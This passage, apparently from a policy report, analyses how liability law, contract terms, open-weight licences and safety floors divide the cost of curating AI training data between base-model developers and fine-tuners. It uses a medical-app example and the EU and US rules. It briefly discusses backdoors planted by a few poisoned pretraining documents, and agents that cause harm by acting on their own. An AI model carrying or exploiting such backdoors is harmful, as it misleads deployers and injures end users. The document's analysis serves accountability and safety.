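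The developer can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by blaming the app maker's own data. It can also argue that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. Under the development-risk defence, it can argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer knew. A developer could hardly rely on this defence if its training data contained abuse images from a published hash list. It would have a better argument if the defect came from 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions, though that argument weakens as detection methods improve.

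Suppose the patient collects everything from the app's maker, which then seeks reimbursement from the developer. National law governs this second claim. The directive's help with proof is meant for injured people seeking compensation, so the app's maker may have to prove under the ordinary rules that the fault came from the base model. Unlike a buyer testing a model before purchase, it knows which prompt caused the failure. If it can still obtain the original base model, it can run the same prompt and see whether the allergy disappears there too. But failing to reproduce the fault would not clear the developer, because in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues a backdoor appeared only after clean data was added to the poisoned data.

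If such claims usually fail, app makers will bear nearly the whole loss, and the developer's effective share may stay below 25% despite what the directive allows. But the developer can still face claims for ten years after a product goes on sale, and for 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### National laws and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. By 19 June, according to the law firm Covington, Hungary had adopted its law and nine other countries had published bills. The remaining seventeen had apparently not yet published bills.

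The drafts differ on points that matter for data curation. Finland's bill omits the development-risk defence, so a developer there would have to pay for harm caused by planted text even if nobody could have found it. Hungary and the other eight countries keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular industries. The German and Slovak bills leave out the restriction on recovering from small software suppliers. The German drafters considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows companies to waive recovery. Denmark's bill lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's limits courts to evidence that already exists, so a claimant there might be unable to make a developer run a new search of its training data.

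The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have dealt with some of the harm that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. In some countries, these claims can cover discrimination or economic loss. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved that a company was at fault, courts could in many cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output.

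The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament leading work on it, objected, and consumer and civil-society groups asked for new rules. A study that the Parliament commissioned from the law professor Andrea Bertolini went further, recommending strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

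Reviving the original text would probably do little to improve data curation. Claimants would still have to prove fault by showing what filtering a careful developer would have done, and developers publish almost nothing that would help them. Bertolini's approach avoids that difficulty, but it concerns AI systems with high-risk uses, and the loss might again fall mainly on the companies that deploy them.

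### Liability instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. That month David Sacks, a presidential adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

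That policy relies on existing law to identify who should pay, but the law often gives no clear answer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer must be. Both the developer and the company using the system shape its behaviour. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*), and intent is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that there could be no one liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

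Members of Congress have proposed both of the rules that Shavell compared. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This resembles a negligence rule, and a court applying it might have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have filtered hacking material out of its pretraining data. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under her draft, a developer would benefit from curation only if it led to fewer or smaller claims.

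Two Senate bills from 2025 divide responsibility between developers and their customers in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would allow product liability claims against developers and would treat a deployer that substantially modified a system much like a developer, as the EU does. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain information about those products. For the medical app, the AI LEAD Act could give the base-model developer a large share of the loss, while the RISE Act could reduce that share to zero but might also lead the developer to publish more.

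### Apportioning fault along the chain

Without a statute, courts must divide liability case by case. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes that they divide it according to the decisions people made at each stage. Developers choose what a model learns to optimise and which data it trains on. Deployers choose its audience and safeguards, and users choose what to ask. Each party's share would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. If a fine-tuner removed the developer's safeguards, the developer's share would fall.

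In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, an American court let a claim proceed against Google, which Hilbert notes had no direct part in deploying the chatbot. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The allegations had not been proven, but the ruling gives upstream companies some reason to worry about what their customers build.

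Hilbert's approach would suit many problems with data. A developer that knowingly left dangerous material in its training data would bear more of the loss, and a fine-tuner that trained on careless medical advice would bear the resulting loss. But dividing the loss fairly according to each party's conduct may not lead anyone to prevent the harm. If a court found both companies careless and assigned 40% of the loss to the developer, the developer in the ten-fine-tuner example would still rather pay 32 in damages than spend 40 on prevention. To get the cheapest result, the court would have to assign the developer more than half of the loss, even if the fine-tuners had been just as careless.

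Hilbert suggests the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste as a model for cases in which nobody can prove how much each party contributed to the harm. Under that law, each contributor is liable, and one that thinks it owes less must prove it. A similar rule for AI would give developers a good reason to keep records of their data sources, filters and test results, because a company without records could not show that its contribution was small.

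### Free models, uncertain causes and uninsurable losses

The strongest practical objection concerns open-weight models. A developer that earns nothing from a release can avoid both the 40 for prevention and the 80 in liability by not releasing the model. The public would then lose a free model that might be worth far more than the harm it caused. The EU addresses this by exempting non-commercial developers and leaving liability with the companies that build products on their work. Hilbert thinks clear warnings could similarly move responsibility towards the companies and people who use open models, without discouraging their release.

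Both answers protect open release by giving up the incentive for upstream curation, and nobody pays these developers for curation either. They might work tolerably for toxic output, which a fine-tuner can reduce, but not for dangerous knowledge, which a fine-tuner cannot reliably remove. A negligence rule limited to cheap and well-known precautions would be a better compromise. A developer that could avoid liability by paying for a filtering run as cheap as O'Brien and colleagues' would have little reason to withhold its model. Labelling a new hazard or testing the filter could cost much more, so a court should not expect every small developer to do that work itself.

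Uncertain causation is a problem for any liability rule. If victims must prove exactly which data caused an output, developers will almost never pay. If courts presume too much, developers will pay for fine-tuners' mistakes, and fine-tuners will become less careful. The EU's compromise, a presumption that the developer can rebut, at least puts the burden on the company that has the data. It would work best if developers kept copies of their base models and training records, so that experts could reproduce the failure. Hilbert notes that compensation law often accepts doubt about causes. For example, an American programme for people exposed to radiation pays if the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness.

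Some losses are too large for any developer to pay. If a pandemic that began with a model's help cost more than the developer was worth, its owners would pay nothing for any further harm. Insurance is also difficult, because insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. One defect in a popular base model could produce claims against hundreds of fine-tuners in the same week.

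Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. This would require such accidents to happen first, and a model that helped someone make a pathogen might cause none before a catastrophe. Hilbert points to pooled funds, including the insurance pool that American nuclear operators must join and the vaccine tax that funds compensation for people whom vaccines may have injured. The vaccine fund pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money.

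A pooled fund can pay victims when no single company could, but a flat contribution would give developers no reason to clean their data, because filtering would add to their costs without lowering their contribution. Contributions would have to reflect each model's risk, and whoever set them would need better evidence about training data than fine-tuners can get today.

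## Moving the cost by contract and licence

Companies in the supply chain can also agree who will bear a loss before the developer trains the model. In the example with ten fine-tuners, the developer could promise to spend $40 million preventing the defect, and each customer could pay between $4 million and $6 million for that promise. Current contracts instead leave most losses from bad training data with the customer, with an important exception for copyright.

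### The terms that divide a loss

A warranty is a promise that a product has a certain quality, and a seller that breaks it owes the buyer a remedy. A disclaimer withdraws promises that the law would otherwise add to the sale, such as fitness for ordinary use. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, usually lawsuits by outsiders. An acceptable-use rule forbids certain uses of the product. An audit right lets the customer inspect the supplier's records.

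In the liability example, a medical app omits a drug allergy because someone planted documents in the base model's training data. The app's developer would get little help from any of these terms. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation and otherwise provides them "as is". A planted document would put OpenAI in breach of that warranty only if it made the model fail to do something OpenAI had promised in the documentation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no warranty of quality and make customers responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suit their purpose.

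Both companies generally exclude lost profits and cap most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose each of the ten fine-tuners pays $500,000 a year. Even if the defect breached every contract, the developer would owe them at most $5 million in total, so its contractual liability would not justify spending $40 million on prevention.

Acceptable-use rules can weaken the app maker's position further. Google Cloud's service terms prohibit customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes but allow scheduling and other administrative tasks. The app maker would have to argue that writing up a doctor's visit is an administrative task.

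Some indemnities also protect the developer. OpenAI's business customers promise to cover claims related to the applications they build, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to that promise. If the patient sued OpenAI, the company could try to recover the damages from the app's maker, even if the fault began in the training data. Anthropic's customers cover only claims about their own data and about prohibited uses. Neither contract affects the patient's rights, but a broad customer indemnity can shift a loss that liability law placed on the developer back to the fine-tuner.

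The contracts give customers no right to audit training data. OpenAI will give a customer an independent auditor's report once a year, but the report covers security. Google's terms prohibit "using prompts to discover training data". They also let customers run benchmark tests themselves but not through a third party, so a small firm that suspected a defect might need Google's permission to hire a specialist.

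### Open-weight licences

The MIT licence, which many software developers use, provides a product "without warranty of any kind" and rejects all liability. Apache 2.0, under which Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models, does much the same and adds a licence to the contributors' patents. Neither licence restricts what people do with the model.

Meta's own licence for Llama 4 supplies the model "as is", like the MIT and Apache licences, but it bans a list of uses and requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for separate permission. Users must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. They therefore accept more of the risk than users of an MIT or Apache model, and get no promise about the data in return.

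Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives the main responsibility for filtering training data to the model's developer, with a supporting role for those who adapt it. None of the three licences requires this filtering. The same document warns that rules against harmful use may be hard to enforce, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines.

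Apache 2.0 allows anyone who redistributes the software to charge for their own warranty or indemnity, as long as they protect the original contributors from the resulting liability. A hosting company could therefore test a Qwen model and sell a guarantee with it. But it could not clean the pretraining data, so its customers would be paying for testing and insurance.

### What copyright indemnities cover

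Copyright is the one area where developers routinely accept some of the risk from their training data. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, seven large providers had promised by the end of 2023 to protect customers against intellectual property claims, though the promises generally didn't cover people using free versions. A claim might allege that the developer copied a work to train the model, or that the model's output reproduces one. Google has a separate indemnity for each kind of claim, and Anthropic's promise expressly covers the data it used for training.

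Whether the protection continues after a customer changes something depends on the provider.

| Provider | Customer fine-tunes the model | Customer alters the output | Customer turns off filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Output cover continues if the customer had the rights to its data | Output cover ends | Output cover ends |
| OpenAI | Output cover continues if the customer had the rights to its files | Output cover ends | Output cover ends |
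| Anthropic | No cover for claims arising from the customer's changes or data | No cover for claims arising from the changes | No separate rule |

The entries for OpenAI come from its *Service terms* (2026), which also end the cover when a customer combines the output with another company's products. Read literally, this condition could exclude many ordinary apps. Google's conditions apply to claims about output but not to its promise about training data, which makes sense because nothing a customer does later can affect whether Google copied a book lawfully.

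Google's protection does not cover open models. Google disclaims all liability for models it hosts under separate terms, such as an open-source licence, and its definition of a covered model excludes any it has released openly. A fine-tuner that chooses Google's open Gemma models over its Gemini models therefore gives up this protection.

Microsoft (2024) promises to defend customers who have used its guardrails and content filters, and to pay any judgments against them. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* adds conditions for customers who build on Azure OpenAI. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their own product for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone sues. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm, concluded that few customers would meet the conditions.

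These promises give a developer some reason to avoid infringing data, because it must pay when customers lose in court. But a filter that blocks copied passages may reduce those payments more cheaply than cleaning the data would, and most of the conditions concern filters. This weakens the incentive to curate the data, and the filter doesn't protect someone who downloads the weights.

### The Bartz settlement

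A much stronger incentive came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer itself for downloading books from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled after Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies could train on legally purchased books but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion fund for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before fees and costs. If the books had cost $20 each, Anthropic could have bought a copy of each for about $10 million. It saved more than that because it had downloaded millions of books, many of them outside the settlement, but even five million would have cost only $100 million at the same price.

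The law made this claim unusually easy to bring. The pirate libraries' catalogues helped identify the books, and copyright registrations helped identify their owners. American law also sets damages for each infringed work, usually at least $750, so no author had to prove a financial loss. A class action combined hundreds of thousands of small claims into one that was worth a law firm's time. By contrast, the victim of a poisoned document would have to discover the document, trace the harm to it and prove the amount of the loss.

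Anthropic also paid the settlement because of how it got the books rather than what was in them. A model learns the same things from a purchased chemistry textbook as from a pirated copy. A developer that responds by buying its data will have better records of where the data came from, which could help with later safety checks, but it may still train on dangerous material.

The settlement also doesn't end Anthropic's legal exposure. It covers past copying for training, but not claims about the model's output or about Anthropic's conduct on or after 25 August 2025. According to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, it sets no precedent for other developers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued separately. Two appeals filed in August 2026 concern only lawyers'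 fees, while a third, from a class member, challenges the settlement more broadly.

Anthropic's customers paid none of this directly. The company would also find it hard to pass the cost on to them, because its fees depend on what a model is worth to customers and what rivals charge, not on past damages. A developer planning its next model, however, can avoid another such bill by checking its sources.

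### Why safety defects get no similar promise

Part of the explanation is that a copyright indemnity for training data costs the model's developer little. The developer did the copying, so it is already the natural defendant, and promising to protect customers adds little to its risk. But when a medical app injures someone, the natural defendant is the app's maker, so a model developer that promised to cover such injuries would take on losses that now fall mostly on others.

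The promise would also be harder to define. A copyright indemnity applies when someone brings a recognised type of lawsuit, and a court decides who wins. No comparable test separates a safety defect in the data from a bad prompt or careless fine-tuning. Many of the costs, such as the $6 million that each fine-tuner spends on repairs in the example, never lead to a lawsuit.

A developer could make protection conditional instead of refusing to offer it, since it might reasonably fear that protected customers would become careless. Providers that cover customers against copyright claims already require them to use filters and run tests. The size of the possible loss is a stronger objection, because one defect could injure customers of hundreds of apps, but developers could cap the total they pay, as insurers do.

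Customer demand probably matters too. In 2023, fear of copyright lawsuits was an obvious obstacle to selling AI to businesses, and once some providers offered protection, their rivals had a reason to match it. Gao and colleagues found that the software builders they studied often took inadequate precautions when choosing a model, so offering a safety indemnity would win a supplier few customers among them.

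Suppliers can cover risks other than intellectual property when customers want it. In a contract filed with the US securities regulator, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, promises to indemnify a customer for security incidents. This is easier than covering a model's behaviour because CoreWeave controls its own security. However, a base-model developer also controls its own pretraining data.

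### A higher price for a certified model

A developer could sell a version of its model that an outside body has certified as free of a particular defect. If it charged each buyer an extra $5 million, it would need eight buyers to cover the $40 million cost of prevention.

The developer could ask fine-tuners for commitments that take effect only if at least eight sign, so that it doesn't spend the money before it knows how many will buy. Each fine-tuner would have a reason to join, provided the developer could withhold the certified model from those who didn't.

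The certifier would need the same access and proof as any auditor of training data. It would also need to be independent, which is difficult if the developer pays for the certificate and can choose a more lenient certifier next time. Splitting the fee among the buyers would help, but they would also have to negotiate the split.

Under this arrangement, the developer has to keep selling the defective model so that people will pay more for the clean one, even though supplying the clean model to another customer costs nothing extra once it exists. This matters most when the public bears much of the harm, because fine-tuners that expect to lose little themselves will all use the cheaper model.

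### A royalty on downstream revenue

With a royalty, the developer would receive a percentage of fine-tuners' revenue from products built on its model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the closest common arrangement, which is used for hosted models. The fine-tuner pays one fee based on the amount of fine-tuning data and another based on how much people use the finished model. The second fee grows with the product's success, but it depends on usage rather than revenue.

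A royalty can raise enough money for curation without giving the developer a reason to do it. Suppose each of the ten fine-tuners has $100 million in annual revenue and pays the developer 5% of it. The developer receives $50 million a year, more than prevention would cost. But if the developer leaves the defect in and the fine-tuners repair their copies, their revenue stays the same and so does the royalty. Prevention would save them the cost of repairs, but a royalty on revenue gives the developer no share of that saving. Even if the fine-tuners could not repair the defect and each lost $8 million in sales, preventing it would earn the developer only another $4 million.

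Linking the royalty to the model's quality would fix this. If the rate rose to 10% when an independent test found no defect, the developer would collect $100 million, pay $40 million for prevention and keep $60 million. Each fine-tuner would have $90 million left, compared with $89 million after a 5% royalty and its own repair. In this example, any rate between 9% and 11% leaves everyone better off. Fine-tuners can't run the test themselves, because they would pay less if the model failed.

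The developer also has to verify the revenue. That is simple for an app that does one thing, but much harder when the model is a small part of a larger product. If the model can be downloaded, the developer must first find out who is using it, and must also compete with free models. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon 40B model under a licence with a 10% royalty on commercial revenue above $1 million. It dropped the royalty within weeks and switched to Apache 2.0.

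### A warranty on named hazards

A developer cannot vouch for all of its data, but it can promise to pay if a listed hazard is found there. Promises about what the developer did are the easiest to check. For example, it could warrant that it compared every training image with named hash lists on a given date, or that its biology filter caught at least 95% of the dangerous papers in a held-out test set. A promise that the data contains no planted documents would be more valuable to a customer but much harder to enforce.

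The payment for a breach has to be larger the harder the breach is to prove. Suppose that, if the developer does not prevent the defect, its customers have a 20% chance of proving it. The developer will spend $40 million on prevention only if a proven defect would require it to pay each of the ten customers more than $20 million, over three times the $6 million that each would spend on a repair. American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual payment so far above the likely loss. The payment would also have to be exempt from the usual twelve-month cap.

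The developer pays at first and would recover the expected cost through a higher price. The warranty also partly solves the problem of hidden quality, because a customer has some reason to believe a promise backed by a large payment. A developer that knew it had skipped the work would expect to pay out far more under the same warranty.

The obvious way for a developer to avoid a warranty claim is to point to the customer's fine-tuning. Google's one-year warranty for its premium software does not apply if the customer modifies the software. The same exception in a warranty for a base model would exclude nearly every fine-tuner. The warranty should instead cover the model as the developer delivered it. A third party should keep an unmodified copy and records of the training data for testing if a dispute arises.

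### A duty to retest and report

Under the last design, fine-tuners test their adapted models and tell the developer about any defects that seem to come from the base model. Microsoft's copyright conditions already require customers to test their products and keep the results. But customers have to show Microsoft those results only when they make a claim, so other customers may never learn about a problem that one of them finds.

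Sharing reports could make defects much easier to find. If each fine-tuner's tests have a 20% chance of finding a defect, ten independent sets of tests together have an 89% chance. Sharing would also reduce the payment a warranty needs to specify. If proof by one customer entitled all ten to payment, about $4.5 million each, instead of $20 million, would be enough to make the developer prevent the defect. This is less than each customer's repair cost, so a court would have little reason to reject it.

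The fine-tuner pays for the testing, though most of the benefit goes to the developer and its other customers. Without a discount or some other reward, the fine-tuner will test too little, for the same reason that a developer curates too little. It may also hesitate to report a defect in writing, because an injured user's lawyer could later ask for the report. In its acceptable-use policy for Llama, Meta asks users to report bugs that could lead to prohibited uses but offers them nothing in return.

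The contract would have to specify the tests, protect confidential information and set a deadline for the developer to respond and warn other customers. Otherwise the developer could ignore the reports or, worse, refuse to pay under a warranty because a small customer had missed a test. Directions on Microsoft's conclusion about copyright cover suggests this is a real danger.

### Standard terms and small buyers

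Most fine-tuners cannot negotiate these terms. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to a US government agency. A proposed government clause would make the company vouch for its AI supplier, although its only contract with that supplier is a click-through agreement it cannot change. Anthropic can revise its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so a small customer could not rely on keeping a favourable clause.

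A promise in standard terms has the advantage of reaching every customer at once. Google Cloud put its copyright indemnities in its public terms so that customers would get them without amending their contracts. If a few large buyers persuaded a provider to add a data warranty to its standard terms, thousands of small buyers would benefit without paying a lawyer. But a large buyer might equally negotiate a private warranty and leave the standard terms unchanged.

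Open-weight developers have no customers to negotiate with, but they could sell a warranty separately from the model. Anyone could download the weights under Apache 2.0 without the warranty, and companies that wanted it would pay, much as Red Hat sells support for free Linux software. The developer would then have a reason to clean the data, because it would owe money if a hazard listed in the warranty turned up. Many fine-tuners would not pay, because the free version would be the same clean model. The buyers would mainly be companies that needed someone to compensate them, such as suppliers to hospitals, and a developer would need enough of them to cover the whole cost of curation.

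## Legal safety requirements for one stage or for both

A contract shifts the cost of curation only if both companies agree to it, and most fine-tuners have to accept the developer's standard terms. Lawmakers can instead require the base-model developer, the fine-tuner or both to meet a safety floor, a minimum level a company must reach before it may sell its product. Fine-tuners are an obvious target because they are closest to the people a product might harm, but in one economic model a weak floor for fine-tuners alone makes products less safe. In another model, no floor ever reduces safety.

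### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator to the revenue-sharing game from *Fine-Tuning Games*. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for one or both companies.
2. The developer and the fine-tuner agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, or walks away.
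4. The fine-tuner raises the level to β₁, or walks away.

If either company walks away, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety, and the two companies earn

developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

fine-tuner: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of the work. Because the costs are squared, each further unit costs more than the last.

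Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no floor, each company adds 0.25, as in the earlier revenue-sharing example. Safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

The regulator now requires the fine-tuner to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the product already achieves. The developer can respond by spending nothing on safety, which leaves the fine-tuner to raise it from 0 to 0.49 alone. This costs the fine-tuner 0.2401 and leaves it 0.0049 of its revenue. That is still better than walking away, so it complies. The developer earns 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

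Without the floor, it would have been a mistake for the developer to do nothing, because the fine-tuner would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer would have earned 0.125. The floor lets the developer rely on the fine-tuner to make up for the work the developer skips.

The fall is small in this case, but with these numbers any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak floor for the fine-tuner lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. The result still holds if the companies choose the split that maximises their combined earnings once they know the floor. With a floor of 0.49, the developer's share then rises to about 88% and the developer does half the safety work, but the final level is still 0.49.

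In a second version of the game, customers pay for performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues simulated how the two goals interact and found that when only the fine-tuner had to meet a legal safety minimum, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the fine-tuner. Developers could plausibly neglect data curation in the same way, because adding good examples to the pretraining data can lower a model's test scores.

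### Floors for both companies

A floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the fine-tuner gives a much better result. The table compares it with the earlier cases and two others from the same formulas.

| Floor | Developer's level | Final level | Developer earns | Fine-tuner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Fine-tuner 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Fine-tuner 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
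| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, fine-tuner 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor for the fine-tuner alone also doubles safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the fine-tuner in the market and takes all the profit. A floor for the developer alone raises safety at the developer's expense. Of these rules, only the pair of floors leaves both companies better off than no rule. It leads them to do what a single company handling both stages would do.

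A mutual promise to do the extra work would fail, even though both would gain from it, because the fine-tuner moves last. Once the developer has raised safety to 0.5, the fine-tuner earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and raises the level to 1, but 0.3125 if it stops at 0.75. It will stop at 0.75, which leaves the developer with 0.125, less than it would have earned without the agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it contributes only 0.25.

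A legal floor makes the promise credible because breaking it carries a penalty. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. An enforceable contract could do the same, but the companies would have to prove in court how much safety work each had done. A regulator that can inspect the companies is better placed to find this out, although it would have the same difficulty judging the quality of training data.

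### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum at either stage never lowers safety. A minimum for fine-tuners changes nothing if it is below their own target. If it is above the target, they add more data, and the developer collects at least as much as before. A minimum for the developer makes it collect more data unless it already complies. The fine-tuners may then add less, but they still meet their target.

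In the earlier example, ten fine-tuners each had a safety target of 6, and the developer collected 6.25 examples. A regulator could raise the level to 7 in several ways.

| Floor | Developer's examples | Examples per fine-tuner | Safety level | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 3.5 | 6 | 40.25 |
| Fine-tuners must reach 7 | 6.25 | 4.5 | 7 | 50.25 |
| Developer must collect 49 | 49 | 0 | 7 | 48 |
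| Developer must collect 25, fine-tuners must reach 7 | 25 | 2 | 7 | 44 |

If only the fine-tuners must meet a legal minimum, they supply the whole increase in safety. If only the developer must meet one, it has to collect far more data than is efficient, because each extra example improves safety less than the one before. Tsoy does not analyse the two minimums together, but the formulas imply that combining them costs the least. A minimum of 25 for the developer alone would leave safety at 6, though it would cut total spending to 34.

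Strict floors still reduce profits, and Tsoy warns that fine-tuners might stop using the model or that the developer might leave the market.

The two papers disagree about backfiring largely because their fine-tuners behave differently. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the fine-tuner adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has done, so the product becomes less safe if the developer does less. A floor forces the fine-tuner to make up the difference, and the developer takes advantage of this by doing less. Tsoy's fine-tuners aim for a fixed target, so they make up the difference even without a floor, and a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

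The developer's fee also differs. In the revenue-sharing game, the developer receives its share of revenue however much the fine-tuner spends on safety. The developer in Tsoy's model receives a share of what is left after that spending, so it loses part of its fee if it leaves work to its customers. Changing this assumption alone removes the backfiring from the numerical example. If the companies split the gain equally after the developer has finished its work, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the fine-tuner raises it to 0.75. No floor below 0.75 would then change what either company does.

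Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the simplified cost formula and the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Real fees fall somewhere between the two models. A hosted service usually charges by use and does not lower its price because one small customer has spent more on repairs, which is closer to revenue sharing. The fee for a large customer that can threaten to change supplier is closer to Tsoy's assumption.

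The effect of a safety floor also depends on the type of hazard. Fine-tuners can teach a model to refuse requests, but only the developer can filter its pretraining data. If fine-tuners can't meet the floor without a filtered base model, they have to find one, and developers that haven't filtered their data lose the sale. A strict floor for fine-tuners could therefore encourage developers to filter, provided that at least one suitable base model exists.

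Neither paper tests its predictions on a real market. Both assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish every breach, which is a strong assumption for training data.

### What the EU AI Act asks of base-model developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties at both stages, but most of them concern procedures and information rather than a numerical level of safety. Reed and colleagues call this process and standards-based regulation and warn that it can turn into a box-ticking exercise.

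| Company | Main duties that bear on training data | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for downstream firms, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | August 2025 |
| Developer of an open-source model without systemic risk | A copyright policy and the public summary | August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All the duties in the first row, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |
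| Maker of a high-risk product | Data quality, robustness, documentation and human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is about 300 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their biology-filtered models. Only developers of models above this threshold, or of others that the European Commission designates, have a general duty to assess and reduce the risks of the model itself. For smaller models, the Act requires developers to be open about the training data but sets almost no standards for the data's safety.

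A developer must tell downstream firms the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated, which is more than the large developers' standard contracts offer. Regulators can ask for further details, including how the developer looked for unsuitable sources. But the developer does not have to tell a fine-tuner what share of dangerous documents its filter missed, which is the most useful figure for comparing suppliers. Reed and colleagues add that the information is necessarily generic. A developer has to document known biases in its data, but it need not work out how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt differ from those of using it in London.

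Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model's parameters and allow anyone to use, change and share it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a licence does not qualify if it has special terms for companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 has such a term. Alibaba's Apache-licensed Qwen models, the most widely adapted family, would normally be exempt, so people who build on them may be entitled to less information about the models' data than people who build on models that are not exempt.

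The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026, when, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, its AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement. The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore have to pay €300 million, about a thousand times the estimated chip cost of filtering 15 trillion tokens. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

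### Data filtering in the Code of Practice

A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers four main risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering and cleaning training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests and releasing it in stages. A developer may choose among them as long as its measures are appropriate and hold up against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. The Code doesn't specify which hazards to filter or set a minimum success rate.

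For a hosted model, monitoring may be enough, and it can be easier to update than a filter on the pretraining data. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, and fine-tuning removes refusals more easily than it restores filtered knowledge, so the requirement to withstand fine-tuning gives that developer a much stronger reason to filter. The Code's incentive to filter is therefore strongest for the developers who are least likely to recover the cost through a fee.

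Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

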